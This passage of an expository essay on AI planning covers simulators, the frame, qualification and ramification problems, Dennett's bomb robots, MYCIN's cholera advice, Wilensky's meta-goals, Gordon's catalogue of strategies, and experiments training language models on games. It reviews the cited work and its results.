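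The planner also has to decide what to leave out. Someone pouring lemonade at a country fair can ignore the Ferris wheel, but a simulator has no way to determine that the wheel is irrelevant. If its makers include the wheel, it will compute every turn. This wasted computation is one form of the frame problem.

Errands also mix very different scales. A driver starts a 3,000-mile trip to California by moving a key about a centimetre, a distance about 500 million times shorter than the trip. No single time step suits both the key and the trip. *Enhancing Robotic Perception through Synchronized Simulation and Physical Common-Sense Reasoning* replies that better simulators and faster computers keep extending the range of scales a simulation can cover. That is a fair answer where the obstacle is the amount of computation, but more computing power will not enable a planner to infer that the string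 may tangle or that it can leave the Ferris wheel out.

### A simulator tests plans but does not suggest them

Suppose a planner has an excellent simulator, a complete description of the scene and a sensible choice of what to represent. The goal is to get water from a full pitcher into an empty glass. Given any movement of the pitcher, the simulator can compute where the water will go, but it does not generate the movements to test, such as picking up the pitcher and tilting it over the glass.

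There are far too many possible movements for the planner to try them at random. If a robot had just ten options at each of twenty steps, there would be 10²⁰ possible plans, and trying them all at a million simulations a second would take about three million years. Real robots choose from a continuous range of forces and directions at every moment.

Chess has a similar explosion, but a chess program can score an unfinished line of play. In many physical tasks, it is hard to tell whether an unfinished plan is making progress. Zickler and Veloso (2009), in *Efficient Physics-Based Planning*, describe this problem for robots that have to move a ball. The planner controls only the robot, so until the robot touches the ball, every action leaves the ball where it was, and the ball's distance from its target doesn't help the planner choose between actions. They concluded that an unguided search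 would take far too long to be useful while a robot is playing.

They solved this by letting people provide the guidance. The planner grows a tree of simulated situations, much as a chess program does, and uses a physics engine to compute each new one. To guide the search, a programmer first writes a set of "skills", such as driving to a spot or pushing an object towards a target, and a "tactic" that sets when the robot can switch between them. Each skill limits the planner to a range of sensible actions and picks one at random. Zickler and Veloso tested the planner in simulated minigolf and robot soccer.

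Davis and Marcus acknowledge this work as a notable exception to their claim that simulators are poor at planning. They did not expect it to generalise, because both games involve few kinds of actions and physical behaviour. Zickler and Veloso are more optimistic. They describe skills as building blocks that programmers can reuse in new domains, though they concede that some are domain-specific. Either way, the skills contained the knowledge that a ball moves when something pushes it from behind, and the engine only worked out how far it would go.

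The more recent *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division of labour explicit. It presents GenEA, a program that models how people make sense of what others are doing. A symbolic planner selects from a short list of actions, such as picking up a block or putting one in its final position. A motion planner works out the path of the hand, and a physics engine computes what happens to the other blocks. In one example, the builder removes a red block so that the blocks resting on it drop into the right places. The physics engine allows GenEA to find this efficient plan.

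The researchers asked people to infer a builder's goal or next action, with 60 participants in the first experiment. In this and later tasks, GenEA matched people's judgments better than the same planner without a physics engine, and better than OpenAI's GPT-5. So physics adds something important to a planner. But the researchers wrote the list of actions by hand, and the planner searches only for ways to reach a given goal arrangement of blocks.

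### Practising in a simulator

Robots can avoid much of this search by learning in advance. Engineers train a controller by having a simulated robot practise a skill, such as walking or grasping, through trial and error, and then transfer the controller to a real machine. As in chess, each attempt uses few resources, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. Engineers often randomly vary friction, weights and delays during training so that the controller learns to cope with a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones.

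This suits hand-built simulators well, because the engineers create every scene and so have complete information about it. They also choose the task and the score. The robot learns a skill, which a planner can then use as one of its actions. But the robot does not learn when an errand requires that skill unless someone also builds the errand into the simulator.

Even for single skills, success in a simulator does not guarantee success on a real robot. Davis and colleagues note that simulated behaviour is often very far from what real robots do, despite the robotics industry's enormous effort to build reliable simulators. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

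### Language models as a source of proposals

Since 2025, several research groups have replaced hand-written guidance with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulator and a vision-language model together on a real robot arm, in a way that separates their contributions.

The system takes one picture with depth information and an instruction in plain English. The vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identifies the relevant objects. Other programs reconstruct their shapes, and the model estimates physical properties such as weight and friction. The model also chooses one of three physics engines, depending on whether the objects are rigid, stiff but deformable, or soft. It then proposes ten sequences of actions, and the engine simulates them. If none of them works, the model uses the results to propose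 a better one, up to three times. When the model judges that a simulated attempt has succeeded, the robot carries out the plan.

In one task, the robot had to push a carton into line with others without knocking it over. The simulation showed that pushing near the top would topple the carton, so the model chose a lower point. Liu and colleagues ran ten trials of each task with the full system. They then repeated the tests with random proposals in place of the model's, and with the model judging its own proposals without a simulator.

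| Task (successes out of 10) | Full system | Random proposals | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a carton without toppling it | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Stack one bowl inside another | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Lean a box upright against another | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrange a rope in a U shape | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Squeeze Play-Doh into a square | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Push a bottle around an obstacle | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep coffee beans into a box | 7 | 2 | 2 |
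| **Total out of 70** | **50** | **3** | **10** |

The version with random proposals had five times as many proposals, and the model could still try to improve them after seeing the simulations. But it succeeded only three times, because the random actions were usually too far from anything useful for the model to learn much from them. This result is the clearest experimental support for the view that a simulator needs knowledge from elsewhere to narrow the search.

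The last column shows that general knowledge was not enough either. Without the simulator, the model proposed plans that sounded reasonable but failed on details such as where to push or grip. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may well need less help with such details.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025) searches a tree of robot plans in a physics simulator, and a vision-language model diagnoses each failure and suggests a correction. *World Action Planner* (2026) found that planners that sample at random often waste computation on implausible actions, even when they can test them in the true simulator. In *Verify2Act* (2026), the vision-language model only narrows down the possible plans, while a learned simulator and a separate scoring program judge whether they are physically feasible. *ManiDreams* (2026) focuses on testing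 and simulates each candidate action on several copies of the scene to allow for uncertainty about the objects.

In *SIMPACT*, the vision-language model proposed actions, decided which objects to include, chose an engine that suited them and judged whether the result counted as a success. Davis and Marcus had described the last three as work that a simulator cannot do for itself. The most common cause of failure was that the model never found a workable plan. Some other failures came from errors in reconstructing the objects or from plans that worked only in the simulator. The tasks were also much more contained than an errand. Everything relevant was within reach of one robot arm and in view of one camera, and the researchers' instructions stated each task's requirements.

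## Why do plans fail on facts that nobody stated?

A request for a plan to get to the airport leaves out almost everything the plan depends on, unlike the instructions in the *SIMPACT* experiments. Even the PDDL drive action requires only that the person is in the car, the car is at the starting point and a road leads to the destination. A plan can meet all three conditions and still fail because the car's battery is flat.

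Researchers who tried to describe everyday actions in logic ran into three difficulties. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work. The ramification problem is that actions have indirect effects. The frame problem is how to state everything an action leaves unchanged and reason about it efficiently.

### The potato in the tailpipe

A careful modeller could add the battery to the drive action's preconditions, then the key, the fuel and the tyres. The list would still be incomplete. The standard example of a missing condition is a potato in the tailpipe, which stops the engine from starting. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, explains that a modeller should not simply add "no potato in the tailpipe" to the list, because there are countless other obstacles and a planner has to establish each ordinary precondition before it can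 count on the action. The traveller would have to inspect the tailpipe before every trip, and even then someone could block it while the traveller walked to the driver's door.

PDDL treats unstated facts as false, so the planner assumes there is no potato unless the file mentions one, and no inspection is needed. But the modeller still has to anticipate that there could be a potato.

The usual remedy is a single catch-all precondition, such as "nothing unusual is wrong with the car". The planner treats this as true by default and drops it if new information contradicts it. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, which, unlike ordinary logic, allows a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion.

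Suppose someone blocks a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. A program should predict that the engine will not start. It cannot reach this conclusion only by assuming as few abnormalities as possible, because there are just as few if the attempt to block the pipe fails and the engine starts. Thielscher solved this by having the program consider causes. The blocked pipe explains why the engine does not start, but nothing in the story explains why the blocking would fail, so the program assumes that the blocking works.

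This provides a way to represent the knowledge but does not supply it. If the headlights were on all night, a planner also needs a rule connecting headlights with flat batteries before it will drop its assumption that the car will start.

### The suitcase that stays at home

The drive action changes the location of the person and the car, but not of the suitcase in the boot. Since PDDL leaves facts as they were unless an action changes them, the planner will still have the suitcase at home when the car reaches the airport.

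The modeller could add the suitcase to the action's effects, but would then have to add the passport inside the suitcase and the child in the back seat. Stating a general law is better, for instance that anything inside a container is wherever the container is. Lifschitz and colleagues did this for places. In their version of the airport problem, the only direct effect of driving somewhere is that the traveller and the car are there. The other effects follow from two laws, that someone in a place is also in every larger place that contains it, and that they are not in any place separate from it. The program can then work out that a traveller who has reached the airport is still in the county but no longer at the desk.

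Such laws save a lot of writing. They are also the kind of everyday knowledge that the claim about common sense concerns, and the planner cannot derive them from the drive action.

### 100,000 statements that nothing happens

McCarthy's original proof has a gap between its two steps, because it does not establish that the car is still at home once the traveller has walked to it. Lifschitz and colleagues point out that the car might have moved to another part of the world by then. A person would find this possibility silly, but ordinary logic allows anything that the premises do not rule out.

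McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The obvious solution is to write a "frame axiom" for every action and every fact it does not change, such as "walking does not move the car", "walking does not empty the tank" and "telephoning does not move the car". Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so the number of axioms is close to the number of actions times the number of facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 combinations. If each action changes five facts, 500 of those combinations are changes, and the other 99,500 each need a frame axiom.

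The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found a much shorter way to write this down. For each fact, the modeller writes a single "successor-state axiom" that covers everything that can change it:

```
The fact is true after an action
    if and only if
the action makes it true,
    or it was true before and the action does not make it false.
```

For instance, the car is at home after an action if and only if the action was driving it home, or the car was already there and the action was not driving it away. This axiom does not mention walking, telephoning or packing, so those actions leave the car where it was. The 1,000 facts need about 1,000 axioms, which together mention only the 500 real changes.

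The saving comes from the words "if and only if", which require the modeller to list every cause. If the modeller leaves out thieves and tow trucks, the planner will conclude with certainty that the car is still in the drive.

A short description can also be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving the representational side of the frame problem, but not the inferential side. A program that applies them one by one needs a separate inference to carry each fact past each action. For 1,000 facts and a ten-step plan, that is 10,000 inferences, nearly all of them for facts that haven't changed. Thielscher's method treats the state as a single object. An action removes a few facts and adds a few others, and the rest carry over without separate inferences.

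The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". The solutions took decades, and they apply once someone has decided which facts and actions to include.

### Three robots and a bomb

None of this answers Bar-Hillel's question of how a reasoner finds the few facts that matter among all those it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this wider problem was the real discovery behind the frame problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, he illustrates it with a story about three robots.

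The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in memory but had not worked out that the bomb would come along with the battery.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

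The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

The technical solutions would help the first two robots. A law that objects on a wagon move with it would have let R1 infer that the bomb would move too, and with a default that colours stay the same, R1D1 would not have had to prove that the walls kept their colour. But R1D1 could still draw any number of true but useless conclusions, such as the one about the wheels. R2D1 fails because it has to examine each conclusion to dismiss it.

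More accurate knowledge would not help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon and 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the number about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design lets it find the right facts at the right moment.

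McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) accepted most of this but objected to the encyclopedia, because a collection of facts also needs a mechanism that draws conclusions from the facts and acts on them. McCarthy wanted "frame problem" to mean only the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved. But he conceded that nobody had yet built the reasoning mechanism he had proposed in 1958. Existing programs worked because people had debugged their particular facts, and adding more true facts could lead a program to false conclusions.

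### Could anything be relevant?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing limits in advance which facts might bear on the consequences of an action. Even a volcanic eruption in Iceland can make a drive to Heathrow pointless, if the ash closes the airspace. Fodor called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several replies, including that computers can search huge collections very quickly. A search engine can find every page among billions that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". But someone has to type in those two words, and the hard part is working out that bananas and mandolins matter. Similarly, a planner could look up Icelandic volcanoes in an instant, but it would first have to recognize that they might affect its plan.

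Another reply is to write rules for what is relevant in each context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot then has to recognise which context it is in. To do that, it must pick out the relevant features of the situation, which requires a wider context, and so on without end.

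The most practical reply is that people overlook things too, so a planner only has to be about as good as a person. Fodor answered that this does not explain how to decide what to leave out. He is right, but his argument cannot show that no mechanism could do it, because people already find relevant facts well enough to catch most of their flights.

The argument applies most strongly to programs that store knowledge as separate sentences and search through them, which is how AI researchers at the time generally imagined such a system would work. A language model does not look up facts this way, so finding out whether it uses the right ones requires experiments, such as asking it whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

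### The cholera patient

MYCIN, an older medical program, shows how a plan can fail even when every fact in it is correct. It asked about the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria before it recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy, if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else.

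The tetracycline would presumably have killed the bacteria. But cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and the patient would most likely have died from fluid loss long before the two weeks ended.

MYCIN's medical knowledge was sound as far as it went, but it lacked facts that any adult knows: a treatment takes time, the illness continues in the meantime, and medicine can't help a dead patient. The only specialised fact it needed was how quickly cholera kills. *Common Sense Knowledge* identifies the general difficulty as reasoning about events that happen at the same time. The programs McCarthy knew of represented an action by describing the situation after it, so they couldn't represent a second process running during the action. A plan for getting to the airport can fail in the same way if the check-in desk closes during the drive.

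A programmer could have added a rule that cholera patients need fluids, but that would not have fixed the advice on the next fast-moving illness. A general rule that the patient has to survive the treatment would cover both, but MYCIN could not express it because it had no entry for death. A doctor also could not ask MYCIN what would happen if the patient took penicillin.

The gap was easy to miss because, in practice, a doctor would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. Doctors had also thought about the effects of the treatments when they provided MYCIN's rules, and another doctor would read its advice before anyone acted on it. Tests of the program in its intended use measured the quality of its recommendations with this help in place, so they could not show how it would perform if a machine carried out those recommendations directly.

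MYCIN did at least reject bacteria it had no entry for. If a user entered the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified only after MYCIN was finished, the program displayed "unrecognized response". The cholera case was more dangerous because the program gave no sign that anything was wrong.

McCarthy asked experts whether doctors could safely use MYCIN on their own computers. Some thought they could if someone kept its medical facts up to date. Others thought it was usable only in experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limitations.

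### The tower that nobody touched

A physics simulator computes what happens instead of reasoning from statements, which is an advantage for indirect effects. If the bomb had been in the simulated scene, a physics engine would have shown it rolling out of the room on the wagon, without any special rule about wagons.

The frame problem also appears in physics simulation, as wasted computation. Davis and Marcus describe two stable towers of blocks standing well apart. If someone drops a block onto tower A, any onlooker can see at once that tower B will not be affected. But a basic physics engine has to compute all the forces between the blocks in tower B and confirm that they cancel out. It needs very short time steps to predict how tower A will collapse, and it repeats the calculation for tower B at each step, or 3,000 times per simulated second if each step is a third of a millisecond.

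Engineers can avoid some of this. Game engines commonly stop updating an object that has come to rest until something touches it. Davis and Marcus accept that a program can sometimes recognise a repeated situation and reuse the earlier result, but argue that this quickly gets harder as scenes become more complicated. The game engine shortcut also relies on the programmer adding the assumption that an object at rest stays at rest unless something disturbs it, the same default that logicians spent years learning to express.

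Simulation does not solve the qualification problem either. A simulator can predict that a potato in the tailpipe will stop a car only if its developers modelled exhaust gases and someone put the potato in the scene.

### Planning now and repairing later

A good objection is that people do not have complete lists of preconditions either. They set off for the airport without checking the tailpipe, and if the car does not start, they call a taxi. Perhaps a planner needs only a rough plan and the ability to fix it.

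Similarly, Dennett suggests that people usually avoid painting themselves into corners by remembering stories of others who got stuck that way and by checking their progress often, rather than by planning especially well.

There is also a mathematical reason to plan this way. Suppose a traveller has to leave the dog at a kennel and be at the airport by nine. A common method is to plan for each goal separately, then combine the plans if neither interferes with the other. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, considers worlds so complex that no procedure can determine in every case whether plans interfere. In such a world, a planner that must rule out all interference before combining plans may never finish. Pollock's program, OSCAR, therefore assumes that the combined plan will work unless it has a reason to conclude otherwise. It can keep searching for such reasons until it has to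 act, and then it uses the conclusions it has reached so far.

OSCAR treats the persistence of facts in the same provisional way. If something was true earlier, there is reason to believe it is still true, but that reason weakens with time. The car is very probably still in the drive ten minutes after the traveller parked it, but this is less certain after a month abroad.

Better engineering will not remove the problem of incomplete lists. Repairing a plan considerably reduces how much a planner must work out in advance, but the repair takes knowledge too.

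A planner has to notice when something has gone wrong, and it can do so only if it expected something else. In Dennett's example, a robot making a midnight snack should be surprised to find that someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf, so it must have expected the glass to come away in its hand. A traveller who has driven for an hour without seeing a sign for the airport needs some idea of how long the trip should take.

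When an action fails, the planner needs to explain why, because the right repair depends on the cause. If the engine does not start, the traveller should suspect a dead battery long before a potato in the tailpipe. Thielscher extends his logic so that a modeller can rank possible obstacles by likelihood, but the modeller has to know the ranking. Dennett discusses programs that relied on ready-made descriptions of typical situations, such as Roger Schank's "scripts". They did well when events followed the script or an expected variation on it. Otherwise, they could not recover gracefully, and a designer had to add the new case.

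A narrow simulator can help repair a plan when the new situation fits its model. A chess engine can replan after any move the opponent makes because the result is always another chess position. But if the traveller finds a wheel clamp on the car, a simulator that has no way to represent the clamp cannot plan from the new situation.

Finally, some failures cannot be corrected afterwards. MYCIN's patient would have died before receiving better advice, and R1 could not try again with the wagon. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, notes that a program with a plan based on such assumptions can either carry it out at once or first look for facts that might change it. To choose well, the program has to know which mistakes it can correct later. For example, a traveller can replace a forgotten toothbrush at the airport, but not a forgotten passport.

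## What are the rules of strategy, and do they carry over from games?

One rule of strategy is to take the most care over mistakes that can't be corrected later. This rule applies to packing for a flight and to many other situations. Other rules cover what to do when goals conflict, how to save time and money, when to keep options open, when to find out more before committing, and how to allow for what other people know and want. None of these rules is specific to air travel, so a program might be able to learn them somewhere simple, such as a game, and use them everywhere. Whether they carry over this way depends partly on what the rules consist of.

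### Goals about planning

In 1977 the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson published *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, an account of the knowledge people use to follow stories about everyday life. Scripts cover the usual steps in familiar situations, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. When no script fits, people fall back on plans, which are more general ways of reaching goals. Schank and Abelson used "theme" for whatever gives rise to a goal, as hunger gives rise to the goal of eating.

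Wilensky (1981) built on this work in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, arguing that finding a winning chess move is a single difficult problem, whereas everyday life mostly consists of easy problems that affect one another. Someone who needs nails can go to the hardware store, buy them and come home. The same plan works for a hammer. The only difficulty is noticing that someone who needs both should not make two separate trips, and most planning programs of the time could not detect this if the two goals arose independently.

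Wilensky's solution was to treat a problem with a plan as another goal, which he called a meta-goal, and to give it to the same planner. Four general principles create these meta-goals:

- Don't waste resources.
- Achieve as many goals as possible.
- Maximize the value of the goals achieved.
- Avoid impossible goals.

In the hardware store example, the first principle creates the meta-goal of combining the two plans. Wilensky's program PANDORA could do this. It simulated each plan in a hypothetical world before acting, to detect such interactions. Wilensky developed the theory further in his 1983 book *Planning and Understanding*.

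### The newspaper in the rain

Wilensky's best example begins with a man called John, who is about to fetch his newspaper from outside when he notices that it is raining. He wants the paper, but he also wants to stay dry. The planner works through its options roughly from the most specific to the most general:

1. It simulates the normal plan, walking outside, and finds that John would get wet. The second principle creates the meta-goal of resolving the conflict.
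2. It looks for a ready-made solution to this kind of conflict. The usual one is a raincoat, but John can't find his.
3. It works out which step causes the conflict, which is going outside, and looks for a way to get the paper without that step. John could send his dog, Fido.
4. If there is no other way to get the paper, it considers what the paper was for. John wanted the news, so he could listen to the radio.
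5. It considers changing the circumstances. John can't stop the rain, but in another of Wilensky's examples a man who is too ill for a meeting asks his boss to postpone it.
6. If the conflict remains, the third principle applies, and the planner compares the value of having the paper with the value of staying dry. It also considers achieving a goal only partly. John could run, which would get him the paper and leave him less wet than walking.

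The same steps would work for two appointments at the same time. But each step relies on a fact about the world: raincoats keep rain off, dogs can carry newspapers, radio stations broadcast news, and running shortens the time in the rain. Wilensky never suggested that the principles could replace such facts. He assumed that planning for a single goal was simple because the planner could draw on "rather large quantities of world knowledge", and he thought much everyday planning knowledge consisted of ready-made solutions to particular conflicts, such as wearing a raincoat.

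### Time, information and other people

Resources include the planner's own time. Marks, Hammond and Converse's *Planning in an Open World* describes TRUCKER, a program that directed a messenger service's trucks around a simulated Chicago. Customers phoned in orders during the day, and TRUCKER started with only a street map that might be wrong. It had to manage trucks, fuel and cargo space, and more orders could arrive while it planned.

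Combining nearby stops saves fuel, but checking every possible combination after each call would overwhelm the planner. Similarly, a planner with incomplete knowledge should always be looking for more, but learning about the world and storing what it learns can take substantial resources. Marks and colleagues concluded that the right balance depends on the domain and the task, because there is "no such thing as planning-in-general". This is a serious objection to treating strategy as a separate, portable body of knowledge. The advice to gather information before committing may be universal, but the right amount to gather varies. For example, a traveller should check whether the flight is delayed, but need not test every traffic light on the route.

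A plan that involves other people must also account for what they believe. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy suggests that a more advanced MYCIN might need to know that patients will not take bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces them that they need it. The treatment plan would then have to include persuading the patient.

### What 372 strategies have in common

In *Strategy Representation*, Gordon (2003) analysed 372 strategies from ten fields to find out what concepts they require. He took the military strategies from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and the political ones from Machiavelli's *The Prince*. For other fields, he interviewed people who knew them or drew on his own experience. He identified the counting strategies by watching people count, because people are usually unaware that they use any.

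| Field | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 62 | Give repeat customers points they can redeem |
| Government | 60 | After taking power with the nobles' help, win over the public |
| Warfare | 45 | Leave enemies an escape route so they don't fight desperately |
| Musical performance | 39 | Practise with distractions |
| Animal behaviour | 37 | Stay near the burrow in case a bird of prey attacks |
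| Science | 34 | Link research to a field with wealthy backers |
| Education | 32 | Set surprise tests so that students keep studying |
| Relationships | 22 | Have a friend phone halfway through a first date |
| Immunology | 21 | Destroy an infected cell before the virus spreads |
| Counting | 20 | Mark the starting point when counting objects in a circle |

Gordon then defined each strategy as abstractly as possible while still excluding everything else. The musical example came from a pianist who had lost his place when a phone rang during a competition. Afterwards, he practised with alarm clocks and kitchen timers set to go off at odd times. The definition does not mention pianos, so it would also fit a surgeon or a soldier who trained this way.

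The definitions used planning terms 8,844 times. After merging synonyms, Gordon had 974 concepts, which he sorted into 48 groups. Some groups concern the planning process, such as scheduling or explaining failures. Others cover time, space, physical objects, resources, emotions, and other agents and their beliefs. Gordon (2004) describes the result as the components of "our commonsense understanding of intentional action".

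One of Machiavelli's strategies shows why so many concepts are necessary. A ruler can gain renown by encouraging an enemy and then crushing them. In Gordon's definition, the ruler wants people to believe that nobody else is better suited to rule. An enemy has conflicting goals but has lacked the means to pursue them. The ruler tricks the enemy into believing that an opportunity has come, waits for the attack to start, destroys the enemy and makes sure the public knows. A program needs concepts of belief, reputation, opportunity and timing to represent this strategy. Even the simpler-sounding strategy of staying near the burrow requires comparing how long a hawk takes to arrive with how long it takes to run home.

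The figure of 974 is a rough count, because one researcher chose the strategies and worded the definitions, and another might have split or merged the concepts differently. New concepts were still appearing when he stopped, although more slowly. The definitions were also too informal for a program to use directly. But his wording is unlikely to explain the range of concepts, since deceiving an enemy, for example, involves false beliefs however one describes it.

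Some strategies can be defined without this vocabulary. In a formal model, keeping options open can mean preferring states from which many other states are reachable. A program can count those states, and chess engines do something similar when they score a position higher for having mobile pieces. But the count depends on what the model contains. A refundable ticket keeps a traveller's options open because the airline will return the money, but a program can count that option only if its model includes refunds.

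Gordon (2001) makes a similar point in *Playing Chess with Machiavelli*, where he imagines Machiavelli letting a pawn threaten his king before mercilessly destroying the pawn. Ordinary chess software would record only a captured pawn. Software that recognised the strategy might make the opposing pieces retreat from a king with a reputation for ruthlessness.

### Training language models on games

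Some games do involve other people's beliefs and intentions. In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, players negotiate alliances they are free to break. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that Meta's program CICERO reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate strategic planning algorithm. Meta built CICERO to win at Diplomacy, whereas *SPIRAL* investigates whether playing games makes a language model better at other tasks.

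A language model has an advantage over AlphaZero here because it can read questions about things other than a board. In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of a game and writes out its reasoning before each move. Each side receives a reward only at the end, based on whether it won or lost. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The method compares each result with the average for that game and side to allow for advantages such as moving first.

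The researchers used three small games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn Poker, which has a deck of three cards. They then gave the models eight standard tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%, but imitating 25,000 expert games raised it to only 39.7%.

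Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained heavily on reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. This suggests that much of the large gain came from teaching an unfinished model to reason at length, which other kinds of training can also do.

### Which habits carry over

The games do exercise some general habits. Suppose a player in Kuhn Poker holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets. Calling the bet would certainly lose two chips, while folding loses one:

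```
expected value of calling = 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2
expected value of folding = −1
```

The player should therefore fold. The calculation relies on two habits that are also useful in mathematics, considering each case separately and comparing expected values. Liu and colleagues had another language model look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures cannot prove that the model learned either habit from the games, since many mathematics problems call for case analysis anyway.

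In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the general habits directly. They distinguished reasoning useful only in the game, such as "King beats Queen", from reasoning such as listing the cases and computing their expected value. During training, GPT-4 rated how abstract the model's reasoning was, and games with low ratings had less effect on the model. The method also rewarded reasoning that developed from one turn to the next. The resulting model scored 60% on one mathematics competition, compared with 50% before training. When they reran SPIRAL's own code, the model it produced scored 45%, although Liu and colleagues had reported a large gain on the same test. The test has only 40 questions, so the drop from 50% to 45% is two answers, but the conflict between the two papers' results is a reason not to rely on any single score.

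A better-controlled experiment came from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new games and checked each one by having a different model program the same rules independently. A larger model then played these games and the three from SPIRAL against itself, and smaller models learned from its written reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained the smaller models on the same amount of text from other sources. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests:

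| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| The games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| The larger collection of games | 62.5 |

The second row shows that the model had not merely learned the answer format. But ordinary problems produced most of the same gain, so the games themselves added less than two points. On another model, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems did better than the games, by 53.7% to 47.9%.

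The games taught fairly specific skills. Scores rose by 28.5 points in logical reasoning, 18.9 in keeping track of changing situations, and 13.2 in mathematics, but by only 6.7 in general knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the new games' advantage over SPIRAL's in mathematics to the arithmetic that players need for scoring. Variety also helped, as increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 with the same amount of training raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%.

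In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 100 games, including puzzles, arcade games and survival games. Its score on Reasoning Gym, a large set of generated problems, rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. Training with the same method gave 62.3% when using mathematics problems and 59.0% when using programming problems. But the game-trained model showed no clear improvement on competition mathematics or on repairing real software. Its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one of the two software tests and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on the other, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

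### Skill at one game, and skill at another

If games taught general strategy, training on one game should help with others. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on each of the three SPIRAL games and tested them against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn Poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 |
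| None, random moves | 24.5 | 31.3 | 8.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Kuhn Poker | 31.0 | 48.5 | 28.7 |
| Negotiation | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 |
| All three | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

Each model improved most at the game it was trained on. Training on tic-tac-toe or poker roughly doubled the success rate at negotiation. But the models trained on tic-tac-toe or negotiation played poker worse than a program making random moves, and the negotiation model played poker worse than it had before training.

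The researchers also tested unfamiliar games, but the results are less impressive than they look. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the untrained model won 0.2% of games, each specialist won more than 97%, and a standard instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. The untrained model probably lacked some basic ability to take part in the game, so learning any of the three games was enough to fix that.

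The gap between general habits and domain knowledge is even clearer in chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. In the most successful version, a specialised chess network scored each move the model proposed by estimating the chance of winning after it. The network itself solved 95.4% of such puzzles, but the language models levelled off at 25% to 30%.

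The models learned to examine possible moves in an orderly way, but they could not reliably tell which moves were good. In another experiment, the researchers gave two of the models 1,000 examples of detailed chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The two models' explanations became more thorough, but their results did not improve, and one model got worse.

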